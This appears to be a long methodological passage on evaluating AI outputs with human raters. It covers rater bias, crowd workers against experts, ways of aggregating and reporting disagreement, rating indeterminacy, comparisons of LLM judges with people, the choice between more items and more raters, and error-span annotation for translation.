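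Estimates of how strongly length influences raters vary. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the effect as consistent but modest, and finds that no single feature explains people's choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which studied answers to research questions, estimated the effect of length on the win rate at 21.4%. The data and measures differ too much to compare these results directly, so evaluators should estimate the effect in their own voting data rather than rely on a published figure.

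Whether ratings reward accurate citations can depend on who votes. In *Search Arena* (2025), citations irrelevant to the claim beside them raised an answer's chances almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and the number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. The voters apparently liked to see citations but seldom opened them. In SciArena, where researchers judge answers about the scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claim, and length influenced them less ($\gamma$ of 0.141). Their knowledge of the field probably helped, though people with a research question also have more reason to care whether a source is real.

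Raters also differ in what they want. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human preferences and found that Arena voters did not seem to favour politer answers, although raters in the other collections did. Arena voters also did not noticeably favour less harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users tend to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused. Such praise may be a valid measure of what those users wanted, but a shop that wants courteous and lawful replies needs ratings from other people.

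### Crowd workers and experts

Crowd workers' ratings can fall well short of experts'. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a pool of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. They used 21 items, such as whether the reply encouraged the person to say more. The median kappa for agreement was 0.58 among the experts, but 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 items.

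The written explanations suggest why. When one supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three marked it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues think crowd workers may give the speaker credit for good intentions.

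For some of the conversations the crowd workers had an hour of training, and for others several crowd workers rated each conversation, but neither closed the gap. Averaging could not be expected to remove a shared tendency. If every rater's score contains the same bias $b$ and an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ raters has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

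If ratings have a bias of half a point and a $\sigma$ of one point, the mean squared error is 0.45 with five raters and 0.26 with a hundred. Adding raters cannot reduce it below 0.25, the square of the bias. The ranking is still correct if the bias is the same for every system, but a system that has learned to sound well-meaning will benefit from the bias more than its rivals.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, got worse results with hotel descriptions. A language model had written short highlights to help travellers choose a hotel, and 124 crowd workers had to mark any words that the full description did not support. The whole exercise cost almost £800 and included precautions such as three pilot studies and a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which falsely claimed that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers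 passed. The company's own experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors.

These crowd workers reported errors that weren't there, whereas those in Hosking and colleagues' study missed real ones. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers could not quickly find a fact in a long description, they marked it as unsupported. Raters who can't check a fact may rely instead on the tone of the text or on suspicion. The direction of the bias can therefore change with the task, so an evaluator can't correct it with a fixed adjustment.

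Crowd workers did better on a simpler version of the hotel task. In an earlier dataset, raters only had to say whether a highlight contained an invented fact, a contradiction, both or neither. Of the 30 raters for each highlight, 19 to 22 passed the attention check. This version had only one check, so the figures are not fully comparable with those from the harder version, but the difference is large.

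Other work also found crowd workers less reliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers classified texts that researchers had already coded. They consistently agreed with the original coders less than those coders agreed with one another. The team disabled copying and pasting to discourage workers from asking a language model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers who saw a model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them, so their answers partly reflected the model's suggestions.

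### Panels that did well

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a good panel. Ten physicians graded five language models' answers to German medical questions. All ten graded the same 200 questions independently. They agreed on 84% of the verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. Agreement between each physician and the majority of the other nine was higher, at 88%.

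Medical knowledge only partly explains the physicians' agreement on correctness, because the same physicians agreed far less on how difficult each question was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty). They had a written definition and a reference answer to consult when rating correctness, but only the words "easy", "medium" and "hard" when rating difficulty, and a question that is hard for one specialist may be routine for another.

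The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, physicians would have guessed in some of those cases, and their guesses would have looked the same as considered verdicts.

The physicians probably agreed more often because they shared a reference answer, as may also have happened with the graders of the finance questions. But the physicians were told to judge medical accuracy and could recognise a valid alternative to the reference, so their verdicts are much better evidence of correctness than a non-expert's impression would be.

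People without professional expertise can also give reliable ratings if the question is narrow and they can check the answer. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the researchers used the web to check individual claims from biographies written by a language model. They agreed on 88% of 109 English claims (kappa 0.73). Checking one date or job title is much easier than deciding whether a whole biography is accurate.

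Very high agreement between raters may just mean that the answers were easy to tell apart. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Some were presumably sensible and others close to nonsense. The same nine people might agree much less about two answers from leading models.

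### Judgements that only people can supply

The ratings discussed so far have mostly stood in for something else, such as whether a statement is true. For tone, usefulness, taste and fitness for a purpose, people's judgement is much closer to being what the evaluator wants to measure. If most customers find a reply rude, it is rude in the sense that matters to the shop, and a reference answer about returns can't show otherwise. An expert in politeness might explain or predict the customers' reaction, but couldn't correct it.

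Even the empathy study contains some evidence for this. The crowd workers agreed best with the experts on whether a reply expressed warmth, compassion or concern, with a kappa of 0.70, which was higher than any pair of experts achieved with each other on that item. The crowd workers' hour of training may have helped, as may the use of the experts' median, which is steadier than one expert's rating, but most people have also practised recognising warmth all their lives.

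For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also reported how the reply made them feel. On six of nine items, the crowd workers' ratings matched these reports better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If the aim is to make people feel understood, their own reports are the natural standard, and the experts' ratings matched them poorly.

Another possible explanation is that recipients and crowd workers look alike only because both scored generously out of politeness, while the experts were stricter. This form of kappa falls when two groups score at different levels, even if they rank the conversations in the same order. Comparing only the rankings would help to settle this.

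Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are the right people to ask. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, notes that claims that AI is better than people at empathy rest on third-party raters. Those raters were neither the people in distress nor trained to help them. Their preferences are good evidence of what onlookers like to read, but may not show what helps people in distress.

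To judge whether a text is useful or fit for its purpose, raters need to know what it is for. The hotel highlights were meant to be flattering, so the team did not count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors even when the description did not support them. A program that checks every phrase against the description would flag them. The company's experts also sorted the 60 items marked as errors by their likely effect on the business. Of these, 32 were not errors, 13 were unlikely to draw complaints, 13 might draw complaints without a claim for compensation, and only 2 were serious. A word-overlap score can't measure how serious an error is, because that depends on what hotel guests will tolerate.

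Human ratings are most clearly trustworthy when they measure taste. If the shop wants to know which of two product descriptions its customers prefer, it can measure this directly by asking a sample of them, whereas a reference description would reflect only one employee's preference. Raters can also recognise a good answer that nobody had thought of, which is how those at the WMT competition could place machine translations above the human ones.

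This authority is limited because usefulness usually depends partly on facts, which someone has to check separately. A customer may sincerely rate a reply about a store's return policy as useful, then change her mind when the store refuses her return.

### Conditions for relying on a rating

The shop can rely on a rating if it asks one question at a time and gives it to someone who can answer it, either from their own reaction or from material that they have time to read. For the headphones replies, that might mean the following:

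| Question | Suitable rater | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply rude? | Customers | The question and the reply |
| Is the returns limit right? | An employee | The current policy and an option to abstain |
| Which product description is more appealing? | Likely buyers | Both descriptions, with their order varied |
| Is the reply fit to send? | Staff who handle complaints | The policy and the customer's situation |

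Raters' overall preferences are still useful for choosing between equally accurate systems. They are least trustworthy when one system is wrong more often and the raters can't tell, or when a developer has trained one of the systems on the same kind of ratings.

The shop can also test its raters by writing 50 polished, confident replies that are wrong and mixing them with ordinary ones. If the raters approve 8, they miss about 16% of such errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 29%. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real mistakes. Absurd errors would test only whether raters are paying attention, and Hosking and colleagues' raters missed false statements even when they were. If the shop then trains a new version of the assistant on its raters' scores, it should plant new errors in that version's style, since the 16% estimate may no longer apply.

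## What should be done when raters disagree?

Even suitable raters with enough time and the right material will disagree about some replies. Suppose three of the shop's employees judge "No. Day 40 is past the limit." to be rude and two don't. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not explain whether leaving out a greeting is enough to make a reply rude. The reply might be fine in a quick chat but cold in an email, and the employees don't know which it was. Or they may understand the question but have different ideas of good manners.

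Asking five more employees for ratings would help if someone had pressed the wrong button, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it would not make unclear instructions clearer.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | How to detect it | Do more raters help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The same person gives a different answer to the same item later, or fails an easy check | Yes, if the slips are independent | Add raters or drop careless ones |
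| Unclear instructions | Disagreement clusters on one criterion and falls when raters get a definition | No, the average mixes answers to different questions | Rewrite the criterion and rate again |
| Several reasonable readings | One person accepts more than one answer when allowed to | Only to measure the split | Add context or allow several answers |
| Different tastes or values | Each person is consistent, and the split survives clear instructions and full context | Only to measure the split | Decide whose opinion counts |

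One test for carelessness is to show the employees 50 of the same replies a few weeks later. The delay makes them less likely to answer from memory. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, an employee would agree with her own earlier verdicts about as often as with her colleagues'. If she repeats 95% of her own verdicts but matches her colleagues on only 70%, something else is causing them to disagree.

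To test the instructions, the shop can give a clearer version to half the raters, chosen at random, and compare agreement within each half. But a version that raises agreement can also make the ratings less accurate. If it says that a reply is rude only if it contains an insult, the employees will probably agree much more, because they are now looking for insults, but customers may still find a reply rude when it contains none.

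### Disagreement on criteria and on totals

Agreement can also differ between the parts of a grade and the total. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), two to five trained raters graded each of 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. They applied a list of criteria, most of them yes-or-no questions, and a program averaged the results into a composite score. These are some of the values of Krippendorff's alpha for the four economics tasks:

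| Criterion | Saving energy | Pilots' strike | Start-up location | Wind park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Refers to the problem | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Number of arguments (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Composite score | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The raters agreed poorly on most criteria but fairly well on the composite. The medical tasks had similar composite values, from 0.57 to 0.75. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that the raters agree more on an overall assessment than on its parts.

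That conclusion goes a little too far, because no rater gave an overall grade. Averaging scores across criteria tends to raise agreement by itself, since a rater who is too generous on one criterion may be too strict on another. Two raters can also reach the same total for different reasons, one marking the answer down for lacking a conclusion and the other for being incoherent. The composite may be good enough for ranking students, but a student couldn't use it to see what to improve.

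The study also shows how to narrow down the cause of a disagreement. Agreement about conclusions was close to chance only in the energy task, and Baumartz and colleagues trace this mainly to rater B. B differed from rater A, but not from rater C, on whether the answers to that task contained coherent economic argument. An evaluator can check for this kind of pattern by computing agreement for every pair of raters. If all pairs disagree about a criterion, the criterion is probably unclear. If only the pairs that include one person disagree, that person may have misunderstood the criterion, or may be the only one who understood it.

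### Combining the ratings

Most evaluators take a majority vote or a median. This works well when raters make careless errors. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if a reply is misleading enough that each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time. A majority vote also hides the size of the majority, so a reply that three of five raters find rude gets the same label as one that all five find rude.

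Adjudication means that another person, usually a more expert one, reviews the conflicting ratings and decides. It suits questions with a correct answer, such as what the returns limit is, which a manager can look up if two employees disagree. If they disagree about manners, the manager's verdict is one more opinion, though the shop may want its manager to set the standard. The evaluator should keep the original ratings, because agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. The experts who rated news summaries for SummEval, for instance, agreed much more once they could see one another's scores.

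A third method estimates how strict each rater is and corrects for it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of hateful comments. It assumes that

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = e^{\,q-d-s-t_k}.$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that a rater gives an item the score $k$ on a question. The item's underlying quality is $q$, the difficulty of getting a high score on the question is $d$, and the rater's severity is $s$. The threshold $t_k$ reflects how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

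Suppose employees pass (1) or fail (0) replies for courtesy, and a reply has $q = 1$ on a question with $d = t_1 = 0$. A lenient employee with a severity of −1 has an 88% chance of passing it, and a strict one with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance. Once the model has estimated both severities, the reply's score no longer depends on which employee rated it.

The model can estimate severity only if there is some overlap in the replies that raters score. If one employee rates only Monday's replies and another rates only Tuesday's, nobody can tell whether low scores on Monday come from a strict employee or from worse replies. The basic model also assumes that an employee is equally strict about everything, and it cannot determine who is right. If the strict employee is the only one who notices that a reply is condescending, the correction will partly remove a judgement that the shop needed.

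Rasch models can reveal faults that agreement coefficients miss. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each comment, most of them with five possible answers. The language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (alpha = 0.758), but the estimated thresholds between the answers were out of order. The language models apparently did not use the five answers as five increasing degrees, so an evaluator should probably merge some of the answers. The creators of the questions had already reduced several questions to two answers after finding similar problems with human raters.

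The last option is to keep all the ratings and report that, say, 60% of employees find the reply rude. This is the most faithful record when tastes differ. A shop still needs a rule for deciding whether to send the reply, such as holding back anything that more than 20% of raters find rude. But it can choose that rule openly and change it later without having the replies rated again.

### Forced choices and rating indeterminacy

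Even a full distribution can mislead if each rater had to choose a single answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), "rating indeterminacy" means that a rater could consider more than one answer correct. It can come from ambiguity, where the item lacks context, such as whether the shop's reply was a chat message or an email. It can also come from vagueness, where nobody has fully defined the property being rated, such as rudeness.

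Suppose ten raters must mark a reply as either "rude" or "not rude", and three choose "rude". All ten may be sure of their answers. Or the other seven may think both answers are reasonable and choose the more favorable one. In the first case, 30% of the raters consider "rude" a reasonable answer, and in the second, all of them do, but their forced choices are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, researchers can infer the underlying opinions from forced choices only if the instructions leave each rater with just one reasonable answer. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever "rude" and "not rude" are both reasonable.

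The lost information matters when an evaluator uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge. A judge might be just as uncertain as the seven raters about whether a reply is rude, but choose "rude" when all seven chose otherwise. Measured by forced choices, it disagrees with all of them. Another judge might make the same choices as the raters but differ from them considerably on which replies could reasonably seem rude.

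Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 11 tasks, such as rating toxicity and factual consistency. They prompted each model for a single answer and also for every reasonable answer. The models differed widely in which single answer they gave when more than one was reasonable. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability that a model that chose the negative answer would also list the positive one as reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

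On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh when Guerdan and colleagues measured agreement with the single answers people were forced to choose. When they allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude's decisions about which texts to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

The 30% figure rests partly on an assumption about how much doubt the human raters had, because they had given only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried various amounts of hidden doubt, within the range they had measured in the models. The figure therefore shows how badly an evaluator could choose, which may be much worse than the usual error. On one task, the judge that scored best on the usual measure also performed best in use. However, the assumption about people doesn't explain every reversal. On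 summary fluency, forced choices selected a poor judge even when Guerdan and colleagues assumed that people had no hidden doubt, because the models' ratings still contained some.

The best remedy is to tell raters how to resolve doubt. If the shop wants to hold back any reply that a customer could reasonably find rude, it can tell its raters to mark such replies as rude. If it can't settle on a rule, it can let them tick every answer they consider reasonable. An evaluator who already has forced choices, where raters had to pick one answer, can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with the whole distribution of forced choices instead of the majority vote. This did nearly as well as their own method when hidden doubt was low.

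### Judges that seem to beat people

Pooling several ratings into one label also makes it harder to compare a judge with people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three tests of LLM judges for software work:

- Six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. They scored from 0 to 4 how well each message described what had changed and how well it explained why.
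- Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of code, from a pool of nine raters.
- Nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

He and colleagues sorted the items into groups of high, partial and low consensus. A commit message was in the high group if all six raters gave it the same score, in the partial group if their scores spanned one point, and in the low group if they spanned two or more. A code summary was in the high group if all three raters gave it the same score, in the partial group if two did, and in the low group if all three scores differed. Nine students rated readability, and that many raters almost never agree completely, so the high group needed at least five to give the median score, and the partial group needed three or four.

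Raters often disagreed about the commit messages: 45% fell in the low-agreement group for what had changed, and 50% for why. This disagreement is hard to see in the overall alphas of 0.57 for what and 0.69 for why, but within the low-agreement groups alpha was only 0.24 and 0.40. For readability, the looser rule placed only 7% of the code in the low-agreement group, even though overall alpha was just 0.23. The size of a group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that defines it.

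This table gives the results for how well the commit messages explained why. GPT-4 was the best judge in the original study.

| Consensus | Share of messages | Agreement among the six people | One person and the median of the other five | GPT-4 and the median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Partial | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Low | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
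| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the contested messages, GPT-4 scores 0.63 against the median of six people, while individual people score 0.40 against each other. The median is an easier target because much of the individual error cancels out, so these scores don't show that GPT-4 easily beats people.

A small calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose each score is the message's true quality plus an independent error, both with a variance of 1. The scores of two raters then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge with exactly the same amount of error as a rater has a correlation with the average of six raters of

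$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{6}\right)}} \approx 0.65.$$

The judge seems better than people although it is no better than any one of them. In a fair comparison, each person's scores are compared with the same kind of target as the judge's. He and colleagues therefore compared each rater's scores with the median of the other five. On the contested messages, this raised the human figure from 0.40 to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Across all the messages, people were slightly ahead.

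The held-out comparison doesn't remove a second advantage, which comes from how the contested items were selected. Suppose two raters score a summary 1 and 5. The summary counts as contested because they disagree, so they are bound to look inconsistent on it. A newcomer who gives it a 3 matches their midpoint. The newcomer may look better without having any special insight, because the summary was not selected for the newcomer's errors.

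He and colleagues tested this on the code summaries by putting a person in the judge's place. In ratings of how adequately contested summaries covered the content, this person seemed to beat the other two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored against the same two people on the same summaries, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent superiority on contested summaries is therefore no evidence that it judges better than people.

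He and colleagues had six raters per commit message, so they could use three to sort the messages and the other three for the comparison. With this split, GPT-4's lead on contested explanations fell to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters instead of a median, but that comparison still used groups defined by the same raters.

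Sorting the messages also inflates the human figure for the high group, which is 1.00 by definition. When the held-out person had no part in the sorting, the figure fell to 0.76, and GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

Newer models did not consistently agree with people better than the original judges did. On explanations of why, agreement across all messages was between 0.60 and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. The newer models may not be worse judges of code, since He and colleagues reused the original prompts and the human raters may have been wrong. One system, CodeVisionary, has several copies of a model discuss the score. It agreed with the students' median for readability more closely (0.52) than a typical held-out student did (0.40).

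For evaluators who need a single score, He and colleagues propose giving each item more weight the more closely people agree on it than they would by scoring at random. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, while ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get a weight of 0. The contested explanations make up half of the commit messages but only 17% of the weight. This weighting is a reasonable way to rank judges but gives little information about how they handle contested items. He and colleagues recommend also reporting the consensus groups and keeping people involved in reviewing the contested items.

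### More items or more raters?

With money for 600 ratings, the shop could have one person rate each of 600 replies or three people rate each of 200. If it wants to know the assistant's average score, it should usually choose the 600 replies.

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives reply $i$, and write it as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average the shop wants to know, $a_i$ is how much better or worse than average the reply is, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's error. Their variances are $\sigma_I^2$ for items and $\sigma_R^2$ for raters. Averaging $K$ ratings of a reply divides only the rater variance by $K$. Averaging over $N$ replies then divides everything by $N$, so

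$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2/K}{N}.$$

If the item variance is 0.5 and the rater variance is 1, one rater on each of 600 replies gives a mean rating with a variance of $1.5/600 = 0.0025$. Three raters on each of 200 replies give a variance of $0.833/200 \approx 0.0042$. With three raters per reply, the shop would need 1,000 ratings to match the precision of 600 ratings with one rater per reply.

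The choice doesn't depend on these particular variances. For a fixed budget of $B = NK$ ratings, the formula becomes $(K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2)/B$, which rises with each extra rater per reply. The rater variance contributes the same amount however the shop divides the ratings, so adding raters per reply only reduces the number of different replies in the sample.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. In simulated repetitions of a study, rankings of systems were consistently more stable when one person rated each of $n$ documents than when two people rated each of $n/2$ documents.

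The formula assumes that the replies are a random sample of the ones the shop cares about, that the raters' errors are independent and average zero, and that only the number of ratings affects the cost. If preparing a new item costs $c$ times as much as one rating, the best number of raters per item is about

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}}.$$

With the same variances and $c = 8$, the result is four raters. $c$ might be 8 if every test question needs a long document that an expert has to write.

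Using several raters per item also helps when there are few items. If the shop has only 50 real complaints to test on, going from one rater to 12 reduces the variance from 0.030 to about 0.012. More raters can't reduce it below 0.010, because 50 complaints are a small sample of all possible ones. If the shop cares only about those 50, the item variance no longer matters, and 12 raters reduce the variance to 0.0017.

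The shop also needs several raters per reply to get a trustworthy label for each one, for example to decide whether to send the reply or to check an LLM judge. With the same variances, a single rating has a reliability of only 0.33, the average of three ratings has 0.60, and the average of 12 has 0.86. Six hundred single ratings can therefore give a precise overall average even though each rating is a poor guide to the individual reply.

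Lenient and strict raters break the assumption of independent errors, because a lenient employee raises the score of every reply she rates. Suppose 0.1 of the rater variance of 1 comes from such lasting differences, and five employees share the work equally. Their leniency adds $0.1/5 = 0.02$ to the variance of the average, about eight times the 0.0025 calculated above. Having the same five employees rate more replies, or rate each reply several times, doesn't reduce this part. The shop can have more employees rate replies, or estimate each one's leniency from replies that several of them have rated. To compare two assistants, it can have every employee rate equal numbers of replies from both, so that leniency largely cancels out.

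*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) confirms that ignoring individual raters' habits makes results look more certain than they are. When its statistical tests accounted for these habits, differences between systems became less significant, and establishing them took more ratings.

Finally, an evaluator may want to know how opinion is divided, which a single rating per item can't show. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulations based on real ratings of subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. It compared a model whose answers varied just as people's did and a distorted version of that model, and looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two apart, trying up to 500 raters per item.

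One measure, accuracy, was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched people's most common answer. Another, total variation, compared the full distributions of answers. In this table, "raters" means the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at the smallest sufficient budget.

| Question | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters |
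|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job changes in tweets | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item were best for accuracy on every question but the last, while the best number for total variation was always at least 40. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, an article about the study, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to match a majority vote, and often more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

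The advice to match the design to the measure is sound, but the largest panels in the table are not realistic targets. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight comments. With 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. One tweet was enough in the simulation because the simulated tweets in that set were almost interchangeable, with item variance close to zero. Real test items usually differ much more. Pandita and colleagues also found that the confidence intervals for total variation were generally narrowest with one to ten raters, and they had not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

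The shop can use more raters for some replies than for others. It could spend its 600 ratings on 450 replies with one rater each and 50 randomly chosen replies with three each. This still covers 500 replies, and the shop can use the 50 replies with three raters to estimate the rater variance and see which questions its employees disagree on.

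## What do written reasons add to a score?

Three trained examiners for the Thai bar, the qualifying examination for lawyers, gave the same essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had all three grade 15 answers, including this one. For each answer, the examiners had the same question, reference answer and official grading rules. The question for this essay was whether a seller could demand payment from a company for 20 refrigerators that two former directors had bought in its name and kept. They bought them after the company registered a change of directors but before the government published the change.

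The essay answered yes, which matches the reference answer. The examiner who gave it a 1 commented that "the reasoning omits Section 1023/1, the decisive provision", which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The examiner who gave it a 7 noticed the same gap but described the provision as "implicit but not named". Their comments show that they disagreed about how much the omission mattered. Under the grading rules, a correct answer gets 0 to 1 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", but the rules don't specify which label fits an essay that omits a decisive provision.

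Without the comments, the score of 1 could be a slip or a misreading. The comments make it fairly clear that the remedy is for the Bar Council to decide how much the omission should lower the score.

A second essay on the same question got 1, 7 and 7, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat it as another case of the same dispute. But the strict examiner gave a different reason, commenting that the essay ignores the distinction between registering a change of directors and publishing it. GPT-5.4 Pro, one of 26 LLM judges in the study, wrote that the essay does cite this distinction. The two disagree about what the essay contains, which anyone can check by reading it.

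### Four uses of a reason

Besides separating errors from differences of opinion, a written reason lets a second person check whether a rating rests on a real fault. The strict examiner also wrote that the first essay relied on Section 1023 alone, but the only section number in the published translation is 66. The examiner may have meant that the essay applied Section 1023 without naming it. The complaint about Section 1023/1 still holds, but one detail of the comment is doubtful, and a reader could not have learned that from the score of 1.

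Reasons also help developers see what to fix, as even the one-word reason "Rude" does for the shop. With many reasons, developers can see trade-offs that a total score hides. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divided the errors that raters had marked in translations into errors of meaning and errors of fluency. For 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems in five data sets, the system that did better on meaning did worse on fluency. A developer whose system comes second overall might therefore need to improve either its accuracy or its fluency.

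Finally, written reasons can help improve reference answers and rubrics. If an employee rejects a reply with the comment "wrong, we also offer store credit", the shop can add store credit to the reference answer. If several customers complain that replies don't mention the receipt, it can add a line about the receipt to the rubric.

### Marked errors in translation

Translation researchers often ask for reasons in a fixed form that a program can count. The most detailed common format is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater marks each error span, meaning the faulty stretch of text, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or spelling, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set these weights:

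| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| A passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral (purely the rater's opinion) | 0 |

Suppose the German version of the shop's policy is correct, and a system translates it as "Opened head phones can be returned after 30 day's." A rater would mark "can" as a major error because the German means "cannot". The rater would also mark "head phones" and "day's" as minor spelling errors. The penalty is $5 + 1 + 1 = 7$ points. If the final full stop were missing too, the penalty would be 7.1.

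The "neutral" severity lets raters record a personal preference without lowering the score. They still have to decide what counts as a preference, but the format at least prompts them to do so.

The weight of 5 for a major error is partly a practical choice. Freitag and colleagues kept minor errors at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose the one that best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. They also limited raters to the five worst errors in each passage, so a passage with only minor errors can't score worse than one with a major error. A publisher of novels might care more about style, and it could change the weights and recompute every score from the recorded errors without new ratings.

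Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler format, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters mark error spans as major or minor, without categories, and then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The separate score avoids two problems with adding up penalties. A passage with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and the same passage written out twice gets 20, although it is no worse. A single mistake can also produce two marks. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for typing something in. The verb's two parts were separated in the sentence, so the rater marked both, but still gave the translation a score of 70.

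Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 English-to-German systems and a human translation. The raters' overall scores put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation by experts. Scores computed from the ESA marks alone agreed less well with the experts.

In a comparison of two groups of ESA raters, the second group marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the first (1.00 against 0.45), so it was twice as harsh by penalty points. Yet the average overall score it gave was slightly higher (84.5 against 81.8). The second group was apparently more thorough, or pickier about small things, without thinking less of the translations.

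*Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a newer version, in which raters see several translations of the same document at once. It also ties scores to descriptions, so that a translation that needs light proofreading, for example, gets 65 to 80, and one that needs a major rewrite gets 25 to 40.

### Revising earlier marks

A second rater can correct a list of marked errors, but can do little with a bare score of 70 except give another score. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this by having professional translators revise the errors marked in news translations. The translators did not know whether the marks were their own from earlier, another translator's or an automatic system's. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German.

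| Source of the earlier marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New errors per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81%, 83% | 11%, 10% | 30, 41 |
| Another person | 62%, 67% | 25%, 21% | 59, 55 |
| An automatic system | 48%, 48% | 29%, 25% | 174, 202 |

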